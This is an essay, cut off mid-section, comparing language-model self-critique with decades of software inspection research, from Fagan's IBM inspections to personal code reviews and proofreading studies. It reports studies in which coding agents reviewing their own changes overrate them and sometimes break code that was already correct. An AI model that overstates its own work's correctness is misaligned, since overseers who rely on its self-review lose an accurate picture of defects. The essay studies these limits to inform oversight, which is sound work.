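# Why self-critique fails, and what research on independent inspection says about AI oversight

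## What is self-critique, and why compare it with software inspection?

In work on artificial intelligence, self-critique means that a model reviews its own output without outside information. For example, a user asks a model for an answer, then asks the same model whether the answer is right. If the model then rewrites the answer based on its own criticism, the whole process is called self-correction. Both are easy to do because they take only another message. Their obvious weakness is that the model is both the author of the work and its reviewer.

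Software engineers found the same weakness in people decades earlier. An inspection is a formal review of a design or code, with fixed roles and steps. Its purpose is to find defects, leaving the fixes for later. A defect is a fault that makes the work fail or depart from its specification. Michael Fagan developed the best-known form at IBM and published it in 1976. Engineers have since run experiments on how well people find errors in their own work and how best to organise colleagues to check it. Research on models that check themselves is only a few years old, so the older experiments are a useful source of hypotheses about when a second look is worthwhile, and of ways to measure it.

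### How a model comes to review its own work

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a lesson from Claude's developer, Anthropic, distinguishes two sources that a model's answers draw on. One is the knowledge that training left in the model's parameters. The other is the context, which is everything the model reads before it answers: instructions, the user's messages, any documents, and its own earlier replies.

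Anthropic's *Context windows* explains that each reply a model writes in a conversation becomes part of its input for the next turn. So when a user asks "is that right?", the model reads its answer together with everything that led up to it, including any argument it has already made for that answer. In a new conversation, or fresh session, the reviewing model reads the work without the exchange that produced it.

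*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues) describes the usual self-correction loop as an initial response, feedback on it, and a refined response. The loop is meant to help because recognising an error should be easier than avoiding it, but sometimes it isn't, and a revision can lower accuracy. The paper also counts revision based on feedback from a code interpreter or a web search as self-correction. When such feedback does not rest on a model's opinion, it should be called an external check instead, because a failed test gives the model information that rereading may not.

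Programming offers the clearest example. The programmer Simon Willison defines an agent as software that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. The software calls a language model, carries out the actions the model requests, and feeds the results back. A coding agent's tools include one that executes code. Checking is part of its normal routine, which Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides into gathering context, taking action and verifying results.

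After such an agent writes a change to a program, the same model can be asked whether the change is correct. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, using 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark whose tasks require changes averaging 107 lines across about four files. A second agent, built on the same model as the first, received the task and the finished change, could read the code, and estimated the probability that the change was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 73%, but 35% of its changes were correct. For Gemini 3 Pro the figures were 77% and 22%, and for Claude Opus 4.5 they were 61% and 27%. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the exact gaps are dated. The second agent did not see the conversation that produced the change, so the overconfidence appeared even in a fresh session.

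One task involved OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue whose search results left out an identifier. The agent's fix, which later failed its tests, added the identifier to the list of fields that the program fetches. The reviewer gave the fix an 85% chance of success because the new line handled the identifier the same way as similar ones. When the researchers told the reviewer to look for faults instead, its estimate fell to 25% because a later function, which assembles the output, still omitted the field.

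### Detecting, locating, repairing

The OpenLibrary case involves three separate jobs: detecting that the change will not work, locating the function that drops the field, and repairing that function so that the field comes through. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) builds a self-correction system from these parts, and *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) measures them one at a time.

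Li gave three older models 500 school arithmetic problems each and collected the wrong answers. GPT-3.5 recognised 137 of its 168 wrong answers as wrong, but corrected only 45 of them when told to check and fix its work. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 15 of 148 but corrected 43. A model can evidently correct an answer it would not have recognised as wrong, probably because solving the problem again sometimes gives the right result. These are small models tested on one kind of problem, so we can't assume the percentages hold for current systems. But the results do show that how well a model recognises its errors is a poor guide to how well it corrects them.

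Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) found in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* that the models of the time were bad at finding a mistake in a chain of reasoning, but did better on all five tasks tested when given its true position. Giving a model the wrong position may be worse than giving it none. When Li supplied the model's own guess at the position instead, corrections fell from 45 to 26 for GPT-3.5 and from 43 to 19 for Claude 3 Haiku. The third model, DeepSeek, went from 5 to 8 out of 30, too few to read much into.

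Li's detection figures also have a gap that matters for every later comparison. The test used wrong answers only, so a model that called everything wrong would have scored 100%. Judging a reviewer takes several measures together:

- Recall is the share of real defects, or of wrong answers, that the review catches.
- Precision is the share of the reviewer's objections that are right.
- The false rejection rate is the share of correct answers that the reviewer rejects.
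- A repair is a revision that turns a wrong answer right, and damage is a revision that turns a right answer wrong.

The numbers below are invented. The same reviewer checks 100 answers from a weaker author and 100 from a stronger one. Among the answers the reviewer rejects, revision repairs a third of the wrong ones and damages three quarters of the correct ones, whichever author wrote them.

| | Weaker author | Stronger author |
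|---|---|---|
| Correct / wrong before review | 60 / 40 | 80 / 20 |
| Wrong answers caught | 30 | 15 |
| Correct answers rejected | 12 | 16 |
| Recall | 30 of 40 = 75% | 15 of 20 = 75% |
| Precision | 30 of 42 = 71% | 15 of 31 = 48% |
| False rejection rate | 12 of 60 = 20% | 16 of 80 = 20% |
| Repairs | 10 | 5 |
| Damage | 9 | 12 |
| Correct after revision | 61 | 73 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in both columns, and its work helps the weaker author slightly and costs the stronger one seven answers. The reason is that a good author leaves few errors to catch and many correct answers to spoil. If *a* is the share of answers correct at the start, *R* the recall, *F* the false rejection rate, *r* the share of caught errors that revision repairs and *d* the share of rejected correct answers that it damages, then

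change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *R* × *r* − *a* × *F* × *d*

provided that the model revises only the answers it objected to. With the invented figures the gain disappears once the author is right 62.5% of the time. In self-critique the author and the reviewer are one model, so *R* and *F* may improve along with *a*, and only an experiment can settle which effect wins.

When coding agents revise their code, they sometimes repair it and sometimes break it. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved every version of the code that agents produced and later ran each one through the benchmark's tests, which the agents never saw. Among runs that reached a correct version, the first edit was already correct in 38% to 82%, depending on the model and the benchmark. The rest needed later edits, though some of their first edits were probably just unfinished. Between 1% and 8% of the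 runs that reached a correct version later broke it and ended with incorrect code. These agents could run code while they worked, so their checking was more than self-critique. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes Mehta's analysis of 1,750 runs by four models, in which most of the models altered code that was already correct.

### Why the question matters now

Many organisations already let AI agents review their own code. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reported in November on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers. Of the respondents, 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and has a commercial interest in how companies see the problem. The figure is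 also based on what respondents believe about their organisations rather than on a count of reviews.

A pull request is a proposed change to a shared code base that waits for approval. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2.83 million written by AI agents on the hosting site GitHub between January 2024 and April 2026. Only 8.8% had a review from an identifiable AI product, usually the one that had written the code. Same-product reviews appeared on 208,145 pull requests, and reviews from a different product on 45,269. The number of pull requests with a same-product review rose from 40 in the first quarter of 2025 to 57,080 in the third. These counts exclude private code, and one product may run several models, so the model that reviewed the code may differ from the one that wrote it.

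In the LeadDev survey, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before it is merged, but what they look for is changing. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Among those who answered the question, 71% said that their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and some interviewees trusted AI review to clear up small defects first. If people leave small defects to the AI reviewer, they may never see the ones it misses, so the AI review's recall matters more than it would if people still read every line.

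### Where people and models differ

The ordinary code review that these surveys describe grew out of inspection as a lighter alternative, without the structured meetings and assigned roles. A model's review of a pull request therefore descends fairly directly from Fagan's work. But inspection research studied people, and models differ from people in fatigue, reputation and memory, so each lesson needs its own test on models before anyone relies on it.

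Developers told Newman and colleagues that the volume and size of AI-assisted changes can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped review. A model need not tire from one review to the next, because each review can start from the same state. The closest equivalent to fatigue is context rot within a single session. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the context grows. An engineer's limit on how much code to inspect at one sitting might therefore carry over as a limit on how much text a reviewing model takes in, but the causes differ, so there is no reason to expect the same number to work.

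Reputation shapes how people give and take criticism. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners about AI-written pull requests. When the contributor was a newcomer, respondents stressed visible participation in the review over the reputation on the contributor's profile. Newman and colleagues found that 31% of respondents thought authors now take comments on their code less personally, while 12% disagreed. Interviewees attributed this to a weaker sense of ownership over AI-written code. A model has no career to protect, but the 73% estimates for work that was right 35% of the time suggest that it can still overrate its own work. Pride is a poor explanation for those estimates, so a remedy that works on people by sparing their pride may do nothing for a model.

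Memory is probably the largest difference. Programmers cannot forget on demand, so even after putting code aside for a week, they remember what they meant it to do and may see that instead of what it does. A model's record of writing the code is in its context, and a user can remove it by opening a new conversation, unless the product carries notes between sessions, as Anthropic says some of its products do. But a new conversation does not change the model's parameters, so author and reviewer still share everything training put there, including any blind spots, which is more than two colleagues ever share. Reviewing does not change the parameters either, whereas people learn from reading each other's code. Newman and colleagues list knowledge transfer among the goals of code review, so comparing only the defects found leaves out part of the purpose of human review.

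## How did Fagan's inspections work, and what did they keep apart?

In *A History of Software Inspections*, Fagan (2002) traces the method to hardware manufacturing, where a design error that reached production meant scrapping the parts and making the batch again. Teams of engineers examined designs after testing and before release, and found many defects that the tests had missed. In 1971 Fagan moved to software and later tried the same approach on part of an operating system. Over three and a half years the developers varied the number of inspectors and their roles, measured the results on real products, and stopped when changes no longer helped.

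The main reason to inspect early was cost. Fagan estimated in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* that reworking an error early cost between a tenth and a hundredth as much as reworking it in the last half of the process. Teams therefore inspected at fixed points, mainly when the detailed design was complete and again when the code first compiled without errors. Each point had exit criteria, conditions the work had to meet before the stage counted as finished.

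### One program, five operations

A typical team had four people. The designer had produced the design, the coder turned it into code, and the tester wrote or ran the tests. The moderator ran the inspection and had to be a competent programmer, but didn't need to be an expert on the program being inspected.

IBM's *Inspections in Application Development*, a manual from 1977, teaches the method with a small COBOL program called CHECKER, which also appears in the sample reports of the 1976 paper. CHECKER reads punched cards about students' courses, tests each field and prints the card with any errors marked. The manual lists 17 errors in it, including these:

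- A surname can fill 14 columns, but the loop that checks it stops after 13.
- The design gives cards of type 46 their own project codes. The code has no branch for type 46, so it rejects cards that are correct.
- The code rejects a full stop in a surname, as the design requires. Here the design is at fault, because it rules out names such as St. John.

The first operation was the overview, in which the designer explained the design to the whole team. Teams usually skipped it for code because the same people had already inspected the design. The second was preparation, in which each member studied the material alone, at about 125 lines of code an hour, to understand what the program should do. Fagan expected people to notice some flagrant errors then, but to find most errors together in the meeting.

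That meeting was the inspection itself. A reader paraphrased the material aloud, covering every piece of logic and every branch. At a design inspection, the reader was usually the coder, who described how to implement the design. For code, IBM usually gave the job to the designer. A reader of CHECKER would have to explain which project codes go with which card types, and anyone following along in the design would have a good chance of noticing that type 46 was never mentioned.

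The team pursued a question only until it recognised an error. The moderator wrote down the error, its type and its severity, and the reading went on. Sessions lasted two hours at most because teams found fewer errors after that, though they recovered after doing different work for a while.

The author then did the rework alone. For CHECKER, the author had to make the loop run once more, add a branch for type 46 and change the design to allow full stops. In follow-up, the moderator checked that the author had resolved every issue. If rework had changed more than 5% of the material, the team met again and inspected all of it. Otherwise, the moderator could check the changes alone or call the team back. The sample report listed an estimated 50 lines of rework in a program of about 400, well over the limit. It also listed 9 person-hours of preparation, 8.8 in the meeting and an estimated 9.5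 for rework and follow-up. That is a lot of labour for 400 lines, so the case for inspection depends on the errors taking even more labour to deal with in testing and maintenance.

### Why the roles were separate

Fagan preferred a moderator from an unrelated project, to preserve objectivity. IBM barred the leader of the development team from moderating, but allowed the leader to take part as an inspector. The moderator chose the inspectors, kept the record, and decided whether the work could move on, so an author who moderated would have controlled most of what the inspection could find.

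IBM had someone other than the author read and paraphrase the work, so that the author's interpretation could not "inadvertently cover up an error". Authors tend to explain what their work should do, and listeners may accept the explanation without checking it against the text. The paraphrase also showed the author whether another person could understand the material. The coder was a particularly good reader at a design inspection, because the coder would soon have to build the program from that document and had good reason to ask about anything unclear.

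This arrangement was harder to keep on small projects, where one person often did several jobs. If the designer had also written the code, they kept the designer's role, and a coder from a related or similar program took the coder's role. If the same person had also done the testing, another coder, preferably with testing experience, took the tester's role. The team therefore kept its separate points of view even when one person had done all the work. A coding agent that designs, writes and tests a change is like that person, but when it also reviews the change, no one else takes the coder's and tester's roles.

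Fagan also separated finding errors from fixing them. He held that a team works best with "only one objective at a time", and barred the meeting from looking for solutions or comparing alternative designs. The 2002 history adds that in experiments, detection fell significantly when the meeting took on even one more objective, but it gives no figures. Doolan (1992), in *Experience with Fagan's Inspection Method*, reports that a software group at Shell Research did, however, allow some discussion during its meetings. The group logged defects at nearly a tenth of the achievable rate, but the discussions turned up many additional defects. Shell was inspecting requirements written in ordinary English, where people may need to argue about what a sentence means before they can agree that it is wrong. Code leaves less room for such arguments, so the two experiences don't necessarily conflict.

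*An Analysis of Defect Densities Found During Software Inspections*, by Kelly, Sherif and Hops, describes a "third hour" that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) added after the inspection meeting for discussing solutions and clearing up open issues. This let inspectors suggest repairs without interrupting the search for defects.

Fagan also gave inspectors checklists and a ranking of the error types that recent inspections had found, because he had observed that people have to be taught or prompted to find errors. One item on the design checklist was whether the program stores every value it calculates. In one sample of 348 errors from code inspections, IBM classed 26% as logic errors and 22% as design errors, so an inspector with limited time knew where to start. The lists gave reviewers a record of how earlier work had gone wrong, which they could not get from the work under review.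 Fagan later dropped the checklists because compilers and similar tools could check many of the items, which were mechanical. This left people free to look for the defects that would otherwise surface in testing or in use.

Follow-up existed because repairs can go wrong. A bad fix is a correction that leaves the old error in place or introduces a new one, which is the same thing as damage in self-correction. The author made the repair, since the author knew the code best, but someone else had to confirm that it worked. The 5% rule treated heavily altered material as new work because the earlier inspection was no longer much evidence about it.

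Finally, Fagan separated inspection results from personnel decisions, writing that managers should not use the results for performance appraisal under any circumstances. IBM explained why. Inspectors knew that colleagues would inspect their work in turn, so if errors counted against people, everyone would have a reason to record fewer of them and to call them minor. Authors would also put off inspections until they had cleaned up their work in private. And a careful inspection finds more errors than a careless one, so the count depends as much on the inspectors as on the author.

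This rule depended on managers' restraint, because the summary report went to the managers of design and development and had columns for the names of the designer and the programmer. Fagan knew of no case in three years in which a manager had used the results against a programmer, but he was promoting the method and might not have heard of every case.

### Inspection and walk-through

Under these rules, the author still took part in the inspection. The designer and the coder made up half the team, and they answered questions, found errors and made the repairs. But they gave up control over the meeting, the reading, the record and the final approval.

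The comparison with a walk-through makes this clearer. A walk-through was the common form of technical review when Fagan was working on inspections, and it too brought colleagues together to look for errors. The developer arranged it, chose the reviewers and usually led them through the material. The same meeting served to teach people about the design and to discuss alternatives. Fagan listed nine differences:

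| | Inspection | Walk-through |
|---|---|---|
| Formal training for the moderator | Yes | No |
| Definite roles for participants | Yes | No |
| Who leads | Moderator | Owner of the material |
| Checklists on how to find errors | Yes | No |
| Past error types guide the search | Yes | No |
| Follow-up to reduce bad fixes | Yes | No |
| Detailed feedback helps the programmer make fewer errors | Yes | Incidental |
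| Teams analyse results to inspect better | Yes | No |
| Teams analyse results to improve development | Yes | No |

In practice, the differences shown in the table were less clear. Walk-throughs varied from place to place, and IBM noted that they came to resemble inspections as teams adopted more of the formalities.

### What the early figures show

The best-known result comes from the insurer Aetna. In 1975 two programmers there wrote a COBOL program of eight modules and 4,439 lines, and teams of three to five people inspected first the design and then the code. The inspections found 38 errors per thousand lines. Unit testing and preparation for the acceptance test found another 8 per thousand, and the acceptance test and six months of use found none. The inspections therefore caught 82% of the errors found. The work took 46.5 programmer-days, including the meetings, while Aetna's estimating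 program had predicted 62.

The 82% is an impressive recall figure, but it covers one small program, and the total leaves out any error still undiscovered after six months. CHECKER gives a rough cross-check. IBM says the average team finds 13 or 14 of its 17 listed errors, or about 80%, though IBM's answer sheet may also miss some errors. Neither source reports how many of the inspectors' objections were mistaken, so precision and the false rejection rate are unknown. In one systems programming project, Fagan found that design and code inspections accounted for about two thirds of the errors reported during development, which suggests that 82% was better than typical.

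The productivity figure comes from a component of a large IBM operating system, with three designers and 13 programmers. After counting the time spent on inspections and the resulting rework, Fagan calculated a 23% gain in coding productivity. The design inspection saved 94 programmer-hours per thousand lines of code, and the code inspection saved 51. A third inspection, after unit testing, took 20 hours more than it saved, and IBM stopped holding it. People sometimes work harder when they know they are being studied, so IBM measured another sample later, once inspections had become routine. The gain was 22%, which makes novelty an unlikely explanation. The baseline is less clear. The 1976 paper compares the result with "the no-inspection case", but according to the manual, the comparable projects used walk-throughs. If the manual is right, the 23% measures the advantage of one kind of group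 review over another, and the gain over no review at all could be larger or smaller.

The same study compared the inspected code with a similar component checked by walk-throughs. In equivalent testing between unit test and system test, the inspected code had 38% fewer errors per thousand lines. The inspections may have removed more errors, or the code may have had fewer to begin with. The study compared only one component of each kind, so its data can't show which explanation is right.

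The difference was bigger in a later pilot at IBM. A team of five used inspections on a system for tracking returned parts, and IBM compared the results with those of a well-regarded project that had used walk-throughs. The inspected system had 1.76 errors per thousand lines in later testing, compared with 8.7 for the other. Output was almost the same, at 153 and 155 lines per person-month. But the projects differed in staff and size, and only the inspected one had a chief programmer.

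In that pilot, the programmers' error rates also fell over the weeks, and people who had so far only inspected others' work seemed to benefit too. Some of the advantage of inspection may therefore have come from programmers learning to make fewer mistakes.

Fagan acknowledged that the results depended on many factors and could not represent every situation. Inspection differed from walk-through in all nine respects, so nobody can say how much of the 38% came from taking the lead away from the author and how much from trained moderators, checklists or checked repairs. Both methods also used colleagues as reviewers. The figures support inspection as a whole, but the effect of independence could be large or small. To separate the effects, researchers had to run controlled experiments that changed only team size or meetings.

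### What later industrial data added

JPL adopted inspections in 1987, and Kelly and colleagues analysed 203 of them from the first three years. Only 34 were inspections of code; the rest covered requirements, designs and tests. Finding a defect took 1.1 staff hours on average, and fixing it and checking the fix took another 0.5. A recent JPL project had spent between 5 and 17 hours fixing each defect during formal testing. This agrees with Fagan's claim that early repairs are cheaper, but the comparison probably overstates the advantage of inspection because the two averages cover different defects. About three quarters of the defects found by inspection were minor, and lack of clarity was among the most common kinds. Formal testing is unlikely to reveal an unclear sentence in a requirements document.

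JPL also had data on code audits, in which one person reviewed the code. Inspections found about three times as many defects per page. This comparison between a team and a single reviewer is more relevant to someone choosing a review process. However, the inspected code was mostly reused, while the audited code was all new. New code would normally contain more defects, so the real advantage may have been larger than threefold. The per-page figure doesn't account for staff time, and a team uses more of it than one person.

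JPL also found that inspections covering more pages caught fewer defects per page, and it advised moderators to cover no more than 40 pages in a two-hour meeting. *Using Statistical Techniques to Improve the Code Inspection Process* (1989), from AT&T Bell Laboratories, used data from more than 900 inspections to work out how fast inspectors should read code and how long they should prepare.

Two other companies reported large savings. At Shell, Doolan calculated that each hour spent inspecting 11 requirements specifications saved almost 30 hours of later repair. Doolan assumed that every major defect would lead to a fault report that took a week to fix, counted 25 minor defects as one more report, and counted each of the most serious defects as ten major ones, a weight Doolan calls arbitrary. The estimated saving would be smaller if programmers had noticed some of the defects while building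 the software, as they often do. Russell (1991), in *Experience with Inspection in Ultralarge-Scale Developments*, studied the inspection of 2.5 million lines of code at Bell-Northern Research and concluded that inspection was still one of the most efficient ways to remove defects. IfSQ's *An hour of inspection saves 30 hours of maintenance* gives Russell's average as 33 hours of maintenance avoided for each hour of inspection.

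Porter, Siy and Votta (1995) were more sceptical in their survey of the evidence, *A Review of Software Inspections*. They accepted that inspections find defects but argued that studies often overstated the benefits and understated the costs, especially on large projects. In their example, the software for an AT&T telephone switch, a typical release needed about 1,500 inspections, each with four or more people, and arranging so many meetings caused delays. They estimated that inspections had lengthened the schedule for one release from 60 weeks to 70.

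Fagan calls the fear of delay a myth, because inspections reduce total effort and often bring delivery forward. The disagreement is partly about whether to count hours of work or calendar time. The savings at IBM, JPL and Shell are in hours of work, while the ten weeks at AT&T are calendar time. A project can save hours of work and still take longer, because people can lose much of the calendar time waiting for a meeting.

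By 2011 the full method had largely fallen out of use in industry. In *Can using Fagan Inspections improve the quality of specification in 2011?*, Jeary, Phalp and colleagues (2011) set out to explore why, given the evidence for it. Fagan, whose company sells training in the method, blames mediocre results on organisations that adopted only parts of it. Partial adoption may well have been common, but his explanation is hard to test when a poor result can itself be taken as evidence that a team left something out. The published data are also skewed towards inspections that followed the rules. JPL excluded 11 reports from its analysis because those inspections had broken the rules.

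## How well do people find errors in their own work?

Fagan kept authors from leading inspections of their own work, but his figures don't show how much authors overlook. A direct test would count the errors that authors miss in their own work and that other people miss in comparable work. Psychologists have done this with essays. For software, most of the evidence comes from logs that programmers kept of their own defects, which show how much authors catch but not how much a colleague would have caught in the same code.

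### Rereading one's own essay

In two experiments from 1993, participants spent 30 minutes writing an essay about student life. They later proofread for errors such as "student like" for "student life" in their own essay, in someone else's essay that was new to them, or in someone else's essay after first seeing a version without errors. When they proofread 20 minutes after writing, people found fewer errors in their own essays than in unfamiliar ones. But previewing someone else's essay helped them find more errors.

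Knowing a text therefore does not in itself make its errors harder to find. Based on the second experiment, which extended the gap to two weeks, the researchers attributed the writers' difficulty to extreme familiarity with the text rather than to having written it. If they are right, writers should find errors more easily as they forget their exact wording, which takes longer than 20 minutes.

Later experiments compared ways of getting to know a text. Participants read an error-free passage and then either copied it out or wrote an essay using the information in it. Both tasks made their proofreading faster, but only copying made it more accurate. Other participants, who composed their own sentences, also proofread faster but no more accurately. Authors may therefore mistake a quick, smooth reading for a sign that the text has no errors.

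In a 2009 experiment, by contrast, familiarity with a text seems to have helped people find errors in it, because the errors stood out. A computer program planted the errors in the small grammatical words of two passages, one written by the participant and one by someone else. Each error was still a real word. The results also suggested that substantially changing the typeface can reduce this advantage, which is weak evidence against the common advice to reread one's work in a new font.

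These findings are not entirely consistent. The writers in the 2009 experiment had not made the errors themselves, and it may be easier to notice a stranger's slip in familiar prose than one's own. These experiments concern slips of wording, where the writer knows the right version, so they provide little evidence about writers who have misunderstood their subject.

### Personal reviews of code

Watts Humphrey of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University began developing the Personal Software Process (PSP) in 1989. Programmers learn it on a course in which they write small programs and log when they made each defect, when they found it and how long it took to fix. They review their own design before writing any code, and review their own code before compiling it, which translates it into a form the computer can run. After compiling, they run unit tests, which try out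 one small part of a program at a time.

*Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (Vallespir and Nichols, 2016) explains how programmers can review their own code. The programmer first takes a break of between an hour and a day, because people who start too soon tend to see what they expect, and those who wait too long forget what they meant. The programmer then prints the code, which makes it easier to mark a defect without stopping to fix it, and reads at most 200 lines an hour. Using a checklist of the defects they tend to make, the programmer checks the whole program for one item at a time.

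The analysis covers the last three programs that about 80 engineers wrote on courses between 2005 and 2010. On average, they found their defects at these stages:

| Stage | Design defects | Code defects |
|---|---|---|
| Author's design review | 53.4% | – |
| Writing the code | 9.6% | – |
| Author's code review | 8.9% | 62.0% |
| Compiling | 2.5% | 16.6% |
| Unit test | 25.7% | 21.4% |

The real recall of the reviews is lower than 53% and 62%, because those figures exclude every defect that the unit tests missed. Vallespir and Nichols assume that the tests caught half of the defects that reached them, which lowers the estimates to 42.5% and 51%. If unit tests catch only about 30%, as in industry data they also cite, the same arithmetic gives 33% and 41%.

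*An Analysis of Code Defect Injection and Removal in PSP* (Vallespir and Nichols, 2012), an earlier report on the same courses, gives a 95% confidence interval of 55% to 69% for the average share of code defects that engineers caught in code review. The standard deviation between engineers was 31 percentage points, so the average is a poor guide to what any one programmer will catch.

About 40% of the code defects were syntax errors, such as typing and punctuation mistakes, many of which a compiler would have reported. Another 26% were errors of function, such as faulty logic or loops, and the sample was too small to show whether authors caught these as often. The exercises were short enough to finish in an afternoon, and the data include no defects in requirements. No colleague reviewed the same programs. Aetna's inspection teams caught 82% of the errors found in their program, but the program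 and the later tests were different, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure what a team adds.

Personal reviews seem to save time. A code defect took an average of 1.9 minutes to fix when its author found it in code review and 14.4 minutes when a unit test revealed it, because after a failed test the programmer still has to find the cause. For design defects, the averages were 5.3 minutes in design review and 23 in unit test. These times leave out the reading done in a review. When Vallespir and Nichols divided all the time spent on each stage by the number of defects removed there, the result was 28 minutes per defect in code review, 39 in unit test and 42 in design review. They conclude that personal reviews improve quality without taking extra time overall. The code review figure supports this better than the design review figure does. The process also included reviews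 for every program in the analysis, so the analysis can't show how much longer testing would have taken without them.

### Authors who annotate their code

Explaining code to someone else also makes an author reread it. Smart Bear Software, which sells a code review tool, collected data on 2,500 reviews by 50 developers at Cisco over ten months ending in 2006. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* reports that authors added notes for reviewers before about 15% of the reviews, and that reviewers found barely any defects in that code. *The Importance of First Impressions* (Conley, 2010) quotes Smart Bear's Jason Cohen, who wrote in his book about the study that annotated reviews never found more than 30 defects per thousand lines and most often found none.

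Smart Bear considered two explanations. Authors may have found and fixed defects while writing their notes, leaving fewer for the reviewers. Or the notes may have steered the reviewers, so that someone told that a line calls a certain function might check that it does without asking whether it should. To decide, the company read a random sample of 300 annotated reviews, which must have been most of them. Many reviewers had argued with the notes or looked at other parts of the code, so the company concluded that the authors had already removed the defects.

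The sample shows that many reviewers were paying attention, but not how many defects they missed. Measuring that would require comparing their findings with a known set of defects or with the faults that surfaced later. Conley suspected that the notes dulled reviewers' judgement, much as hearing a friend's interpretation of a puzzling play affects how one sees it. In a reply to the post, Cohen agreed that the data were not experimental and said that self-selection "might even be the entire story", because more thoughtful developers probably want to discuss their code. If so, the notes may have had no effect. Smart Bear Software's *Best Practices for Peer Code Review* overstates the evidence when it recommends annotation to authors in general and treats the sample as definitive proof that the reviewers were careful.

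Conley proposed giving the same code to two groups of reviewers, with the author's notes for only one. Cohen advised recording which defects each group found as well as how many, since the notes might change what people notice without changing the total. The kind of note may matter too. Another commenter, Gregg Sporar, described leaving notes to admit being new to a language and ask for correction. Such notes could make a reviewer more suspicious.

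### Three causes, and what removes them

Glenford Myers's textbook *The Art of Software Testing* advises programmers to avoid testing their own programs, and gives three reasons. Programmers know what their program should do, so they may not notice when it does something else. They may have misunderstood the task, and will probably check the program against the same misunderstanding. And they don't really want to find errors.

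Waiting before rereading helps most with errors that authors miss because they read what they meant to write. In IBM's CHECKER program, an author who knew that surnames can fill 14 columns could easily have read the loop's 13 as the right number, at least on the day of writing it. A checklist also helps, because someone checking only where loops end has to read the actual number. Another reader doesn't have the intended version in mind unless the author has supplied it in a note.

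People can miss an error caused by a misunderstanding however long they wait before rechecking their work. CHECKER's design ruled out full stops in surnames, and a designer who had not thought of names like St. John would probably not think of them a week later either. A checklist helps only if it happens to include the point, and a personal checklist lists mistakes the programmer already knows about. Another reader can help, but only if they have some independent knowledge of the task. A colleague who just compared CHECKER's code with its design would have missed the error, because both ruled out full stops. To find it, the colleague would have had to ask what real surnames look like.

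Authors probably most need other people to find errors that come from misunderstanding the task, but data on these errors are also the most limited. The PSP figures leave out requirements defects, and the proofreaders had no task to misunderstand. Authors missed a larger share of their design defects in design reviews than of their code defects in code reviews, which would make sense if mistaken ideas are harder to see than slips. But the two reviews involved different material, so the difference could have other causes.

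The wish to be finished is harder to measure. *Software Testing Principles*, an excerpt from Myers's book, describes a subconscious desire to see the correct result. It recommends writing down the exact expected output before running a test, which makes it harder to accept a plausible wrong answer afterwards. A checklist similarly sets a condition for finishing that doesn't depend on how the author feels. A break may restore some patience, but it won't remove the pressure of a deadline. Another reader has less reason to want the work to pass, though a busy colleague may also want to be finished.

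Authors may also check more carefully when they know that someone else will look. Smart Bear Software calls this the ego effect and estimates that reviewing 20% to 33% of the code produces most of the benefit, but cites no measurements for that range. Students on the PSP courses had to find and log defects as part of the exercise, so they had less reason to avoid finding them than a programmer with a deadline, who may do worse.

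### What is left for the next reader

Self-review is still useful. The author needs no briefing and can recognise a departure from the intended design at once, while a colleague may have to ask whether an odd line is deliberate. In *Software Testing as a Social Science*, Kaner (2004) treats the claim that programmers can't find their own bugs as a myth. In *How Many Lightbulbs to Change a Tester?*, Kaner (2003) used estimates that programmers make between 15 and 150 bugs per 100 statements to calculate that they must find and fix between 80% and 99.3% of them before testers see the code. However, programmers find many of those bugs by compiling and running the program, so these percentages don't measure the share they would find by rereading alone.

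Even programmers who fix such high percentages of their own bugs leave some for testers to find. Fixing 80% of 15 bugs per 100 statements leaves three, and fixing 99.3% of 150 leaves about one, so a program of 400 statements would reach the testers with somewhere between 4 and 12. The remaining bugs aren't a random sample of the original ones, because the programmer has already removed those they are good at seeing. Kaner therefore tells testers to look into the programmer's blind spots, and warns that repeating the kinds of test the programmer ran won't find many more bugs.

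Wiegers (1995), in *Improving Quality Through Software Inspections*, argues that author-led walk-throughs can easily miss the defects that other people were brought in to find. Authors lead reviewers through what they already know, and they would probably have corrected any defects they knew about.

It makes sense for authors to review their own work before anyone else does, as Vallespir and Nichols recommend, so that colleagues don't spend their time on typing mistakes. The colleagues should start from the requirements. Nobody has yet run the experiment on annotations, so it would be prudent for them to read the code before the author's notes.

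## How should independent reviewers be organised?

Organising a review means deciding how many people should read the work, whether they should meet, and whether they should all look for the same things. Fagan's method fixed all three choices, but in the 1990s researchers began to vary them separately. A second reviewer helped, but meetings added little or nothing to the number of defects found. How reviewers read may matter more than how they are grouped, though the evidence for particular reading techniques is mixed.

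### One, two or four reviewers

In *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) followed a team at Lucent Technologies for 18 months as it built a compiler for the people who programmed a telephone switch. The team wrote over 55,000 lines of new C++ code. The experiment covered 88 inspections of this code, all part of the team's normal work on a real product.

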